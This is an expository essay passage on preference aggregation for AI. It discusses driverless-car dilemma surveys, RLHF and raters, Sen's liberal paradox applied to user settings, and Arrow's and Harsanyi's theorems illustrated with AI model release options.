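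Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that such a law could lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and driverless cars would prevent 90% of those deaths. If 60% of drivers switch, 460 people still die. If the law discourages some of them and only 40% switch, 640 die. Driverless cars account for 40 of those 640 deaths, so even if the law prevented all 40, 600 people would die, more than the 460 without the law. These adoption figures are invented. Bonnefon and colleagues also caution that their results describe public feeling about a very new issue and may not last.

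### Do the results hold up?

Later studies changed both the questions and the countries, so they test the idea more than they repeat the experiment. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan, and found that most would buy a car that roughly matched their principles. In the UK, 55% thought that all driverless cars should save the greatest number of people, and 46% would choose that setting for their own car. Only 23% would buy a car that protected its occupants. In Japan, 55% wanted all cars to put pedestrians first, and 57% would buy one that did.

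The gap reappeared when people imagined their families. When they imagined a young relative often in the car, the share who would buy the occupant-protecting model rose to 57% in the UK and from 16% to 40% in Japan. When they imagined a young relative often on foot, half the UK respondents and 74% of the Japanese chose to protect pedestrians. Both answers are subjective preferences in Harsanyi's sense, and they differ because the relative is a passenger in one case and a pedestrian in the other.

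Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China which algorithms they would design and which they would buy:

| Algorithm | What it does | Would design | Would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Protects the passenger against pedestrians, but saves the larger group if only pedestrians are at risk | 84% | 77% |
| Rawlsian | Makes the highest individual risk of death as low as possible | 58% | 56% |
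| Utilitarian | Sacrifices the few to save the many | 56% | 44% |
| Egoist | Protects the passenger | 39% | 42% |

Support for the utilitarian car again fell when people were asked what they would buy, but the egoist car was no more popular. The hybrid's popularity is harder to explain. If the choice is between the passenger and five pedestrians, the hybrid kills the pedestrians, as the egoist car does, yet nearly twice as many people would buy it. Perhaps they liked the concern for numbers in the rest of its description. Everyone also saw the four algorithms in the same order, with the hybrid last, which may have affected the answers.

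Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic challenge in *Moral Decision Making*. They point out that Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to imagine being in the car but not being a pedestrian, although every car buyer is also a pedestrian. In their experiments, people who saw both perspectives, with even odds of being in either, were more willing to buy the utilitarian car, and the gap between what people judged moral and what they would buy disappeared. Martin and colleagues conclude that the original gap may have come from the study's materials. A commentary with the same title as the original study, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), also criticised the buying question and proposed asking people separately about their own purchases and other people's.

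Martin and colleagues' result is useful, but it doesn't show that the gap was never real. Giving people even odds of either position is close to Harsanyi's test for impartiality, and it would be odd if impartial people's subjective and ethical preferences still differed. A car buyer knows she will ride in the car, so the gap may remain for her.

Other work suggests that people are less selfish in these dilemmas than one might expect. In the simulation study *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) found a "surprisingly high willingness" among participants to sacrifice themselves for others. Answers also depend on the options offered. *Life and death decisions* describes a survey in which some people could say that cars should treat groups of potential victims equally, instead of having to choose whom to kill. According to Takaguchi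 and colleagues, about 40% of those given this option took it.

The conflict also arose outside these surveys of hypothetical buyers. Martin and colleagues recount that in 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive assured customers that the company's future cars would put their passengers first. By contrast, Takaguchi and colleagues report that a German ethics commission said cars should not sacrifice pedestrians to save their occupants. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that driverless vehicles have since begun to operate in some US cities. If a company owns the cars and sells only rides, passengers no longer buy the algorithm.

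Takaguchi and colleagues would let owners choose the setting, at least at first, arguing that choice would put more safe cars on the road. Far fewer people said they would buy a car if one setting was compulsory. In the UK, 74% were likely to buy one before the programming was specified, compared with 47% if every car had to protect its occupants. But the researchers didn't ask how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings. The setting is also not a personal decision, because the pedestrians who bear the risk never agreed to it.

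### From a personal liking to a general rule

Training on human feedback raises a similar problem. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, argues that developers collect data about individual, one-off choices and use it to make something like laws. Raters each say which answers they like, and the trained system then applies the result to everyone, in conversations the raters never saw.

Suppose a nurse has a side job comparing pairs of answers from a chatbot. When the answers are about a cancer patient's outlook, she picks the one that opens with the survival rate, because she would want to know it. If most other raters share her preference, the chatbot may tell a frightened nineteen-year-old the survival rate before he asks for it. Nobody asked the nurse whether every patient should hear it that way, and after twenty years on a ward she might well have said no.

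Dai claims only that personal preferences do not *necessarily* reflect what people want collectively, which doesn't rule out every use of them. If the nurse dislikes an answer because it is full of spelling mistakes, she probably doesn't want anyone else to get it either. There is also little evidence about how often the two diverge. Dai cites work by Balagopalan and colleagues as possible evidence that people judge facts differently from how they judge whether to apply a rule based on those facts.

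A developer could instead instruct the nurse to choose the answer that would be best for patients in general, which would bring her choice closer to an ethical preference. But whoever writes the instructions decides what "best" includes, so the nurse would be applying their rule as much as expressing her own view.

Dai looks for legitimacy in the process of making a decision. Someone who votes for the losing side in an election may still accept the result because she accepted majority voting beforehand. Dai takes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau the distinction between the "will of all", which can include everyone's separate and conflicting wants, and the "general will", which each person wills as part of the whole. On this view, people must take an active part in forming the general will, rather than only supply data, and commit themselves to it afterwards. Dai adds the philosopher David Estlund's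 condition that the procedure should also be likely to reach good decisions.

By this standard the nurse has agreed to very little, since she only accepted a fee for comparing answers, and the young patient has agreed to nothing. The comparison with elections has a weakness, because most voters were born under majority rule and never chose it either. But voters have a regular chance to vote out the people who made the decision, and the patient does not.

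### Norms for each role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects people's combined preferences as a target, even if someone could collect them properly. One objection is that the total may not reflect what is good for people or morally acceptable. For example, a city might close its addiction clinic to please people who despise addicts. Another is that people have an incentive to lie. If a hospital system maximises satisfied preferences, a patient can move up the queue by exaggerating how badly he wants treatment, while an honest patient waits longer. The calculation would also be intractable for a system that affects many people in many ways.

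The last objection is that people use AI systems for very different things. A triage system should be impartial between patients, but an assistant helping a resident write to the council about the queue should take her side. A single ranking of what society wants from AI would have to describe every such situation in detail to cover both cases correctly.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning each system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated. The triage system would follow rules that patients, doctors and the city had agreed on. The assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant, which plausibly include arguing the resident's case and refusing to invent 500 patients who agree with her. Neither system would need to know how much the residents, taken together, want each outcome.

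A talk abstract, *Alignment is social* (2025), bases a similar proposal on how human societies work. Societies classify some behaviour as acceptable and some as not, through formal and informal institutions, and expect people to act accordingly. They don't get people to behave by giving them all the same preferences, or average ones. For example, a man in a waiting room may badly want to push in but hold back because he knows the other patients would disapprove.

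This approach works rather well for driverless cars. Few people would accept a bus driver who ran over ten pedestrians to save one passenger, even if the passenger had paid a high fare. The driver's duties come from the job and extend to pedestrians as well as passengers. A car company could have similar duties, regardless of what its customers want to buy.

Holding an AI to the standards of its role works less well where people disagree about what the role requires. People who disagree about the hospital queue will also disagree about the right standards for a triage system, and a general-purpose assistant that serves as both tutor and confidant has no settled role. Like Gabriel, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* looks for principles that people could agree on despite their differences, and it presents its case as a research agenda rather than a proof. The people negotiating the norms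 will also have preferences about them, and if they can't all agree, someone will have to decide between those preferences.

### The case for preferences

Preferences are useful as a guide to what people want because they leave evidence and belong to the people concerned. For example, anyone can count how often residents drive to a clinic in the next county, but an official's claim to know what is truly good for the city is impossible to check.

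The evidence still needs interpreting. Many AI researchers assume that people usually, but not always, choose what they prefer. In the most common model, described in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the probability of a choice *c* is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, only β multiplied by the difference in utility affects the probability. If a woman picks soup over an omelette 73% of the time, that product is about 1. She may care a little and choose carefully, or care a lot and choose carelessly, and her choices between the two can't show which. Armstrong and Mindermann, whom the paper cites, showed that even a bias towards simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd possibility that people are systematically choosing what they least want.

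The second advantage remains despite this difficulty. *Environmental economics not dead but thriving*, published in Resources, reports Kopp's reply to critics such as Sagoff. Kopp thinks the real dispute is about paternalism. Economists and philosophers could agree on what makes a life go well, such as health or friendship, but they disagree about how to weight each item. An economist who defers to preferences lets each person set the weights. The dieter can decide that Sunday lunch with her parents is worth two extra kilos, and nutritionists cannot overrule her.

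*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls a related principle ethical individualism. Under this principle, moral evaluation depends only on how individuals evaluate outcomes, and the state and the culture have no separate interests. The principle underlies Harsanyi's theorem about adding up different people's preferences. It is a serious protection, because governments have often sacrificed people to the greatness of the nation, and a rule that counts only what individuals want does not count that greatness as a benefit in itself.

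Critics reply that people's wants can be a poor measure of their well-being. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, De Vita argues that morality needs a basis other than preferences for comparing one person's well-being with another's. An elderly patient who has always received bad care may ask for very little and be delighted to get it. A system that aimed to satisfy preferences could count her care as a success even if she were left in a corridor.

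Defenders of preferences can also answer Sagoff and Dai by arguing that moral views are preferences too. The blog post *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences* argues that people's moral preferences are real and contain all the values relevant to a moral choice. On this account, the developer who trained a blunt chatbot erred by asking the nurse about the wrong preferences, not by relying on preferences. She could have asked what all patients should hear.

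This seems the best reply available, but it gives up part of the first advantage. People reveal a taste in soup every time they choose lunch, but they reveal their preferences about general rules mostly through what they say, and the participants in 2015 could say that a car should sacrifice its passenger without giving anything up. The man waiting for his hip operation may sincerely believe that heart attacks should come first, but he has never run a queue, so the hospital has no past choices of his to check this against. The reply also doesn't answer Dworkin, because the residents who would deny addicts a clinic hold a moral view too and would be glad to have it counted.

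## When a right over one's own affairs conflicts with what everyone prefers

Dworkin thought it unfair to count external preferences, such as a wish to deny addicts a clinic. Amartya Sen found that counting them also creates a logical problem. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he proved that no collective procedure can guarantee each of two people even one small private right and also follow every preference that everyone shares.

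### One book and two readers

The theorem concerns any procedure for choosing between options, and it uses three conditions:

- Unrestricted preferences: the procedure has to reach a choice however people rank the options.
- The Pareto condition, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a private matter to decide, meaning a pair of options that the collective ranking puts in whatever order that person prefers. One of Sen's illustrations was the colour of someone's walls. If she wants them pink, she should have them pink, even if most of the community would like them white.

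Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either a prude reads it (option a), or his lewd neighbour reads it (b), or nobody does (c).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | c: nobody reads it | a: the prude reads it | b: the neighbour reads it |
| Neighbour | a: the prude reads it | b: the neighbour reads it | c: nobody reads it |

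The prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would enjoy reading it, but he would get even more enjoyment from the thought of the prude reading it.

1. Options c and a differ only in whether the prude reads the book. That is his business, so c ranks above a.
2. Options b and c differ only in whether the neighbour reads it. That is the neighbour's business, so b ranks above c.
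3. Both men prefer a to b, so by the Pareto condition a ranks above b.

So c beats a, a beats b, and b beats c. Choosing a overrides the prude's right, choosing c overrides the neighbour's, and choosing b gives both men an outcome they like less than a. Since the procedure must work for any set of rankings, including this one, no procedure meets all three conditions.

Knowing how strongly the two men feel wouldn't help. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, contrasts his own theorem, which economists call the liberal paradox, with Arrow's more famous impossibility theorem about combining rankings. A procedure can escape Arrow's result by comparing how much different people gain or lose, but Sen thinks such comparisons can't satisfactorily resolve the liberal paradox. The prude's right to leave a book alone doesn't depend on whether his disgust is stronger than his neighbour's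 amusement.

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that rights can conflict even without the Pareto condition if people have a somewhat larger right, to decide between any two options that differ only in their own affairs. Suppose Tom and Ida share an office, and each wears a blue or a red shirt. Tom wants to match Ida, and Ida wants to be different. Under Ida's right, "Tom blue, Ida red" ranks above "both blue", and "Tom red, Ida blue" ranks above "both red". Under Tom's right, "both red" ranks above "Tom blue, Ida red", and "both blue" ranks above "Tom red, Ida blue". Every combination therefore ranks below another one.

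Yet in practice, people like Tom and Ida each choose their own shirts. Ida may be annoyed when Tom wears the same colour as her, but he hasn't taken away her right to choose. Perhaps a right to decide one's own affairs doesn't include a right to have one's preferred combination ranked higher.

### Rights as limits and as permitted moves

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a property right as a right to choose among a constrained set of options. For example, an owner may leave his knife wherever he likes, but not in someone else's chest. Nozick extends this idea in his reply to Sen. People first exercise their rights, which removes some options, and society can rank only what is left. The prude removes a by declining to read the book, and his neighbour removes c by reading it. Only b remains, so there is nothing to rank and no cycle.

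This also resolves the shirt case, because Tom and Ida each choose a shirt and nobody ranks the combinations. But the prude and his neighbour still both prefer a to b. Nozick avoids the contradiction by no longer applying the Pareto condition to every option, which Sen's theorem allows. People who think rights matter more than satisfying preferences may find his choice of which condition to drop attractive.

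According to The New York Review of Books, Nozick also argued that it makes no sense to think of a society as choosing, because there are only individuals and their choices. This objection has less force for AI, because a company that trains one model for millions of people does choose how the model behaves.

Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, trace a line from Nozick to later writers who described rights in terms of games. Kotaro Suzumura published one such account with Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik in 1992. In these accounts, a "game form" lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions, and having a right means being free to take any of one's permitted actions, whatever the outcome.

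The outcome can then depend on details that seem unrelated to rights, such as who is offered the book first. If the prude is offered it first, he knows that his neighbour will read it if he declines. That is the outcome he likes least, so he reads it himself. This is option a, which both men prefer to b. If the neighbour is offered it first, he knows that the prude will leave it unread if he declines, so he reads it, which is option b. Both men may read or decline in either case, but whoever sets the order of their turns determines who reads the book.

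Gotoh and colleagues quote Sen's reply to the 1992 paper, which was that the real question is how society decides which actions to permit. They illustrate this with a smoker and a non-smoker in a public space. One game form lets the smoker light up whenever he likes, while another lets the non-smoker forbid it. Both describe rights, and game theory doesn't determine which to adopt. Gotoh and colleagues add that Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura never claimed to have eliminated the paradox, and that Pattanaik and others later found versions of it for game forms too.

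By 1999 Sen accepted part of this criticism. Liberty has a "process aspect", being in charge of one's own choices, and an "opportunity aspect", being able to get what one would choose in private life. He agreed that his theorem had dealt only with opportunity, but thought it just as narrow to look only at process. For example, a woman who is free to choose the color of her walls, but can only buy white paint, is in charge of the choice but can't get any other color.

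### Trading rights and ignoring nosy wishes

Gibbard's solution was to let people waive their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, summarises it as a system of alienable rights, which is consistent with the Pareto condition however people rank the options. Suppose the prude insists on his right to leave the book unread. The neighbour's right then moves the outcome from c to b, which the prude likes less than a, the option he was trying to avoid. He therefore does better to waive his right and read the book. The cycle disappears because c no longer beats a.

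The two men could sign a contract to this effect, but someone would have to check that the prude was reading and not just turning the pages, which is hard to justify as protecting his liberty. Gibbard's rule also uses people's rankings to determine which rights they would waive, without requiring their actual agreement. The prude might rank a above b and still think it degrading to bargain over what he reads.

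Another approach is to discount preferences about other people's private affairs. The economist Julian Blau proved in 1975 that Sen's conflict can arise only if people have such preferences. Sen's own solution, as Gotoh and colleagues describe it, needs only one "liberal individual", who asks society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with what others want in their own private spheres. Suppose the neighbour is liberal. His right puts b above c and the prude's puts c above a, which together put b above a. The neighbour still prefers a to b, but he doesn't ask society to act on that preference. The preference for a is then no longer unanimous, so he gets the book.

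This resembles Mill's refusal to treat disapproval as harm. It works well among people who already respect each other's choices, but a right is most useful when others don't. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* shows that a version of Sen's paradox also arises for republican freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defines roughly as not being at anyone else's mercy. The paper doubts that restricting people's preferences offers an easy way out. If a woman can paint her walls pink only because her neighbours happen not to mind, she is still at their mercy.

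A procedure could instead discard nosy preferences without anyone's cooperation, but an official would then have to decide which preferences are nosy. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* finds neither Gibbard's nor Blau's proposal completely satisfactory. It offers several weaker notions of a right that are compatible with the Pareto condition, but acknowledges that these also have deficiencies.

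### Is a chatbot's opinion a private matter?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to RLHF. Several people rank a model's outputs, and a voting rule combines their rankings. Mishra concludes that a democratic version of this process can let at most one of these people build private ethical preferences into the system, and that any system trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

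His example has two raters and three outputs:

- Output 1: political party X is fascist.
- Output 2: party X is not fascist.
- Output 3: party X has a complicated agenda and fits neither description.

Rater A, who dislikes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal it, ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2. Rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, and that this leads to an inconsistency. But both judgements are consistent with the order 2, 3, 1, as is the only preference A and B share, for output 3 over output 1. Sen's cycle would need B to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3, so that both raters preferred output 1 to output 2. B's first choice would then be the output that calls the party fascist, but Mishra describes B as someone who opposes calling it that.

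A different story could fix the rankings, but the assumption that these outputs are a private matter is harder to fix. Mishra's own definition limits a person's right to options that differ in features private to that person. If one model serves everybody, replacing output 3 with output 2 changes what every user reads about the party and could affect how people vote. Neither rater can claim a right to make that choice alone, and Sen's theorem doesn't apply without two such rights.

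Mishra gives a better example when he discusses policy. A student who uses a chatbot in class may not want to encounter language she considers racist. Her wish is fairly close to a private matter as long as the chatbot can follow it without changing how it responds to her classmates.

His conclusion is also stronger than the theorem supports. Sen proved that every procedure fails for some possible set of preferences, but a procedure may still work for the preferences people actually have. If every student cares only about her own conversations, a system that adapts to each of them can respect all their choices and satisfy the Pareto condition.

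Mishra recommends building systems for particular groups of users, whose preferences developers would have to communicate explicitly during training. That may reduce disagreement about a shared model, but a smaller group could still face Sen's conflict, which can arise with only two people.

### Two sisters with two assistants

Suppose Ana and Beth are adult sisters who live alone, and each has a health assistant that can warn her about her drinking or stay silent. Each finds the warnings tiresome and would rather not hear them, but worries more about her sister's drinking than her own.

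| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Only Beth's assistant warns | Both warn | Neither warns | Only Ana's assistant warns |
| Beth | Only Ana's assistant warns | Both warn | Neither warns | Only Beth's assistant warns |

Each sister has a good claim to decide what her own assistant tells her. Ana's right ranks "only Beth's assistant warns" above "both warn", because the two options differ in whether Ana has to hear the warnings. Beth's right ranks "neither warns" above "only Beth's assistant warns". But both sisters prefer "both warn" to "neither warns", so the three rankings form a cycle. The fourth option, "only Ana's assistant warns", ranks below "neither warns" by Ana's right.

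The simplest design follows Nozick and gives each sister a switch for her own assistant's warnings. Each prefers her own assistant to say nothing, whatever the other does, so both turn the warnings off. This is the third choice of both Ana and Beth, and they would each have had their second if both had left the warnings on.

Discounting nosy preferences gives the same result. The designer asks each sister about both assistants, then ignores her preference about her sister's assistant. This seems harsh when that preference comes from affection. The switches are better because the designer doesn't have to ask the sisters about each other's assistants or judge their motives.

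Gibbard's approach gives both sisters their second choice. The company could offer a linked setting in which each assistant gives warnings as long as the other does. This bargain is much easier to enforce than the one about the book, because software carries it out and nobody has to monitor what anyone reads. Either sister should be able to cancel, which would stop the warnings for both. Ana would then gain nothing by backing out, because she prefers "both warn" to "neither warns", but she could still do so if she changed her mind.

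The linked setting should start only when both sisters agree to it. A system that followed Gibbard's rule literally could infer from Ana's messages that she would accept the bargain, and turn her warnings on without asking her. Even if the inference was right, the system would have acted without her consent. She might also have reasons to refuse that her ranking of the four options doesn't show, such as not wanting Beth to know that she drinks.

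In game-theoretic terms, the company has added a move by offering a linked setting. It lets both sisters have the warnings, which they end up without when they have only separate switches. Each sister controls her own assistant under both designs. Even when users are free to choose, the designer decides what options they have, and should consider whether some users would like to make their choices depend on each other's.

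### Protecting some choices before counting the rest

A developer might want to protect certain user choices first and combine people's preferences only about everything else. The economist M. J. Farrell proposed much the same approach for society in 1976, under the name "Liberal Partition". According to Gotoh and colleagues, society groups together options that differ only in someone's private affairs. It then chooses between the groups, and individuals' own decisions determine which option in the chosen group comes about.

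Grouping the options this way avoids the paradox, but it also ignores the unanimous preference that caused it. In Sen's example, a and c belong together because they differ only in what the prude reads, and b and c belong together because they differ only in what his neighbour reads. All three options are therefore in one group, so society has nothing left to decide, and both men's preference for a over b doesn't count. The four combinations of the sisters' settings likewise form a single group.

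For a developer with millions of users, this is usually a small loss. The Pareto condition applies only when *everyone* prefers one option to another, so it doesn't apply if even one user doesn't care what other people's assistants say about drinking. A stricter version leaves out people who are indifferent, so it would still favor what Ana and Beth both prefer over the result of separate switches. But the developer can offer them the linked setting without imposing warnings on anyone else. Protecting each user's choices while allowing voluntary bargains therefore seems better than offering only separate switches or putting everyone's settings to a vote.

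Deciding what to protect is the harder problem. Farrell thought no line between individual and collective decisions could be drawn without value judgements and political dispute, and expected people who want to leave a great deal to individuals to keep fighting those who would leave very little. Gotoh and colleagues address this dispute by imagining an earlier stage at which people choose the rules, ranking each outcome together with the procedure that produces it. A person can then prefer an outcome reached by free choice to the same outcome reached by command. Gotoh and colleagues work out the conditions under which a collective procedure at this stage can give everyone control over purely personal matters, such as which shirt to wear. They also require the resulting rights to hold whatever preferences people later have.

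An AI company could publish its list of protected settings before collecting any ratings, and commit to keeping a setting on the list even if the ratings show that most people dislike how others use it. If the company drew up the list afterwards, it could limit the list to choices that nobody minded.

A company might prefer a softer protection, in which a safeguard stays on unless everyone affected agrees to remove it. Such defaults can also conflict with one another, even if each works well on its own. In *The preference lattice*, Curello and Sinander (2020) study rules that let society rank one option above another only if every individual consents. They find the exact conditions under which such rules are compatible with a suitable Pareto condition, and they compare the result to Sen's. The conditions are strict, though some natural rules meet them. A designer therefore has to check a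 set of defaults together.

Protecting a choice also limits how a developer can use people's ratings. If Ana gives a high rating to a stern warning about wine from her sister Beth's assistant because she worries about Beth, that rating shouldn't affect what a stranger's assistant tells him. For a protected setting, the developer should use each person's ratings only to adjust that person's assistant. Pooled ratings can still help with rules that no user can reasonably set alone, such as when an assistant may pass on what someone has told it about a relative.

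## Why many preferences do not yield one social ranking

Even if each user's own settings are protected, some decisions cannot be made by any one user. Suppose a company has trained a powerful new AI model. It could publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and alter it. It could instead license the model only to vetted organisations, or keep it in the laboratory. The choice affects everyone, including people who never use the model. The company might try to do what the public wants by asking people to rank the three options and combining their rankings into one.

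### Three groups, three options

Suppose the public consists of three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Open release | Licensed release | No release |
| Cautious | Licensed release | No release | Open release |
| Egalitarians | No release | Open release | Licensed release |

The egalitarians would rather the model didn't exist, but if it does, they want everyone to have it and not just a few large firms. All three rankings make sense. If people vote on the options two at a time, the enthusiasts and the egalitarians prefer open release to licensed release, the enthusiasts and the cautious prefer licensed release to no release, and the cautious and the egalitarians prefer no release to open release. Every option therefore loses to another by two to one.

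The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. Voting on pairs produced a winner in the vote on the hospital queue, where "longest wait first" beat both of its rivals, but it produces none here, even though each group's own ranking is consistent.

A parliament could still reach a decision by voting in two rounds, but whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result. If the first vote is between open and licensed release, open release wins and then loses to no release. If the first vote is between licensed release and no release, the final winner is open release. If it is between no release and open release, the final winner is licensed release. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the economist Kenneth Arrow later said that one reason to want collective rankings without cycles is that a choice shouldn't depend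 on the path people take to it.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had examined one voting method. Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked whether any method at all could do better. The modern version of his theorem has five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the aggregation rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties. Three people ranking three options can produce 2,197 combinations, and the rule has to cope with all of them.
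- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: the collective ranking follows every strict preference that all individuals share, as in Sen's theorem about private rights.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everyone else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. If nobody changes their mind about open against licensed release, society's ranking of that pair stays the same, even if people change their minds about no release.

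Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no aggregation rule satisfies all five.

In the usual proof, a group is decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the group does, whatever other people think. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

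Suppose society ranks open release above licensed release when every member of a group wants this and everyone else wants the opposite. Now let the members rank open release first, licensed release second and no release third, while everyone else ranks licensed release above the other two. By independence, society still ranks open release above licensed release. It also ranks licensed release above no release, because everyone does. To avoid a cycle, it must then rank open release above no release. The outsiders could rank those two options either way, so by independence the group gets its way whenever all its members prefer open release to no release. Similar steps cover every other pair, so the group is decisive.

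The next step brings back Condorcet's cycle. Split a decisive group into two parts. Give one part the enthusiasts' ranking, the other part the cautious ranking, and everyone outside the group the egalitarians' ranking. Both parts prefer licensed release to no release, so society does too. There are then two possibilities:

1. Society ranks open release above no release. Only the enthusiasts want that, so they have got their way against everyone else and are decisive on their own.
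2. Society doesn't rank open release above no release. Licensed release is above no release, so it must also be above open release. Only the cautious want that, so they are decisive on their own.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the split shrinks the decisive group until only one person is left. That person is a dictator, which the fourth condition forbids.

Scholars disagree about how bad this is. The political scientist William Riker concluded that the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others think Arrow's conditions are too demanding, and they most often dispute independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the 2000 American presidential election as an example. Whether voters as a group preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush shouldn't depend on their opinions of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running, but independence also rules out using their opinions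 of Ralph Nader, who was a candidate. Points systems such as the Borda count use that information, but they also give voters more reason to misreport their rankings.

### The price of each way out

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for any rankings people might have, but the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles if the number of voters is odd and everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite point, liking options less the further they are from it in either direction. The winner is then the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other.

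The release options seem to lie on a line from the least to the most restrictive, with licensing in the middle. The enthusiasts and the cautious have single-peaked preferences on this line, but the egalitarians prefer both ends to the middle. If the egalitarians came to see licensing as a tolerable compromise and ranked it second, licensed release would beat each of the other options by two to one.

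No other arrangement of the three release options along a line would make the original rankings single-peaked. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2025) leaves this as an exercise for readers. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, the middle option can't be anybody's last choice. But each release option is some group's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle.

A designer who relies on single-peaked preferences assumes that nobody ranks the options as the egalitarians do. This assumption is reasonable when people care about one thing, such as the temperature of a room. It is riskier for AI, where someone may worry about both misuse and the power of large companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. But the egalitarians' ranking isn't a mistake, so discussion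 may not change it.

Another way out is to offer only two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for any combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats the options equally and responds positively when someone switches sides. This is a strong argument for a referendum, but whoever writes the question can determine the result by choosing which two options to include. Open release beats licensed release, licensed release beats no release, and no release beats open release, each by a two-thirds majority.

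People could also give each option a grade instead of ranking it. Suppose they grade the options like this:

| | Open release | Licensed release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Excellent | Good | Terrible |
| Cautious | Terrible | Excellent | Acceptable |
| Egalitarians | Acceptable | Poor | Excellent |
| Median grade | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

Licensed release wins. Ranking options by their median grades meets versions of all five of Arrow's conditions, because grades contain more information than rankings. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged in an interview that his theorem had not covered this possibility. But the method depends on people meaning the same thing by the same words. If the enthusiasts feel exactly as they did before but are sparing with praise and call licensed release "acceptable", all three options tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports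 that a result much like Arrow's applies again when people's standards may differ widely.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Grades suggest that it might help to know how strongly people feel. In the 1955 paper that distinguished subjective from ethical preferences, Harsanyi also proved a theorem about combining utilities. It concerns lotteries, which are options with uncertain results, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another. He assumed three things:

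- Each person's preferences fit expected utility theory. She has a score for every outcome, and she ranks lotteries by their average score, weighted by probability.
- Society's preferences fit expected utility theory too.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that society's score for an outcome *x* is a weighted sum of individual scores:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

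plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Here uᵢ(x) is person *i*'s utility and wᵢ is the weight society gives it. If society also takes someone's side whenever nobody opposes her, all the weights can be positive.

A coin toss shows why society's score has to be a weighted sum of the individual scores. If a coin decides between two outcomes, each person's score for the toss is halfway between her scores for the outcomes, and society's score for the toss is halfway between its own two scores. By the third assumption, society's score depends only on the individual scores. So moving everyone halfway from one set of scores to another must also move society's score halfway. The same holds for any other odds, and only a weighted sum has this property.

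This result is impressive because it doesn't assume at the start that adding is right. Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society may care about giving people a fair chance. If two equally ill patients need the last hospital bed, a weighted sum with equal weights gives the same score to simply choosing one of them as to tossing a coin, but many people would think the coin toss was fairer.

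Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights open, and choosing them means comparing one person's gains with another's. Suppose three people have these utilities for the release options:

| | Open release | Licensed release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| Teacher | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Bank's security engineer | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 31 | 22 | 16 |

Open release has the highest sum and no release the lowest. But the engineer's numbers represent only her own preferences, including her attitude to risk. They imply that she is indifferent between licensed release for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of no release and a 25% chance of open release, because 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. Giving 10 to open release, 40 to licensed release and 50 to no release represents the same preferences, and she would make the same choices. But the sums become 40 for open release,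 58 for licensed release and 61 for no release, which reverses the collective ranking.

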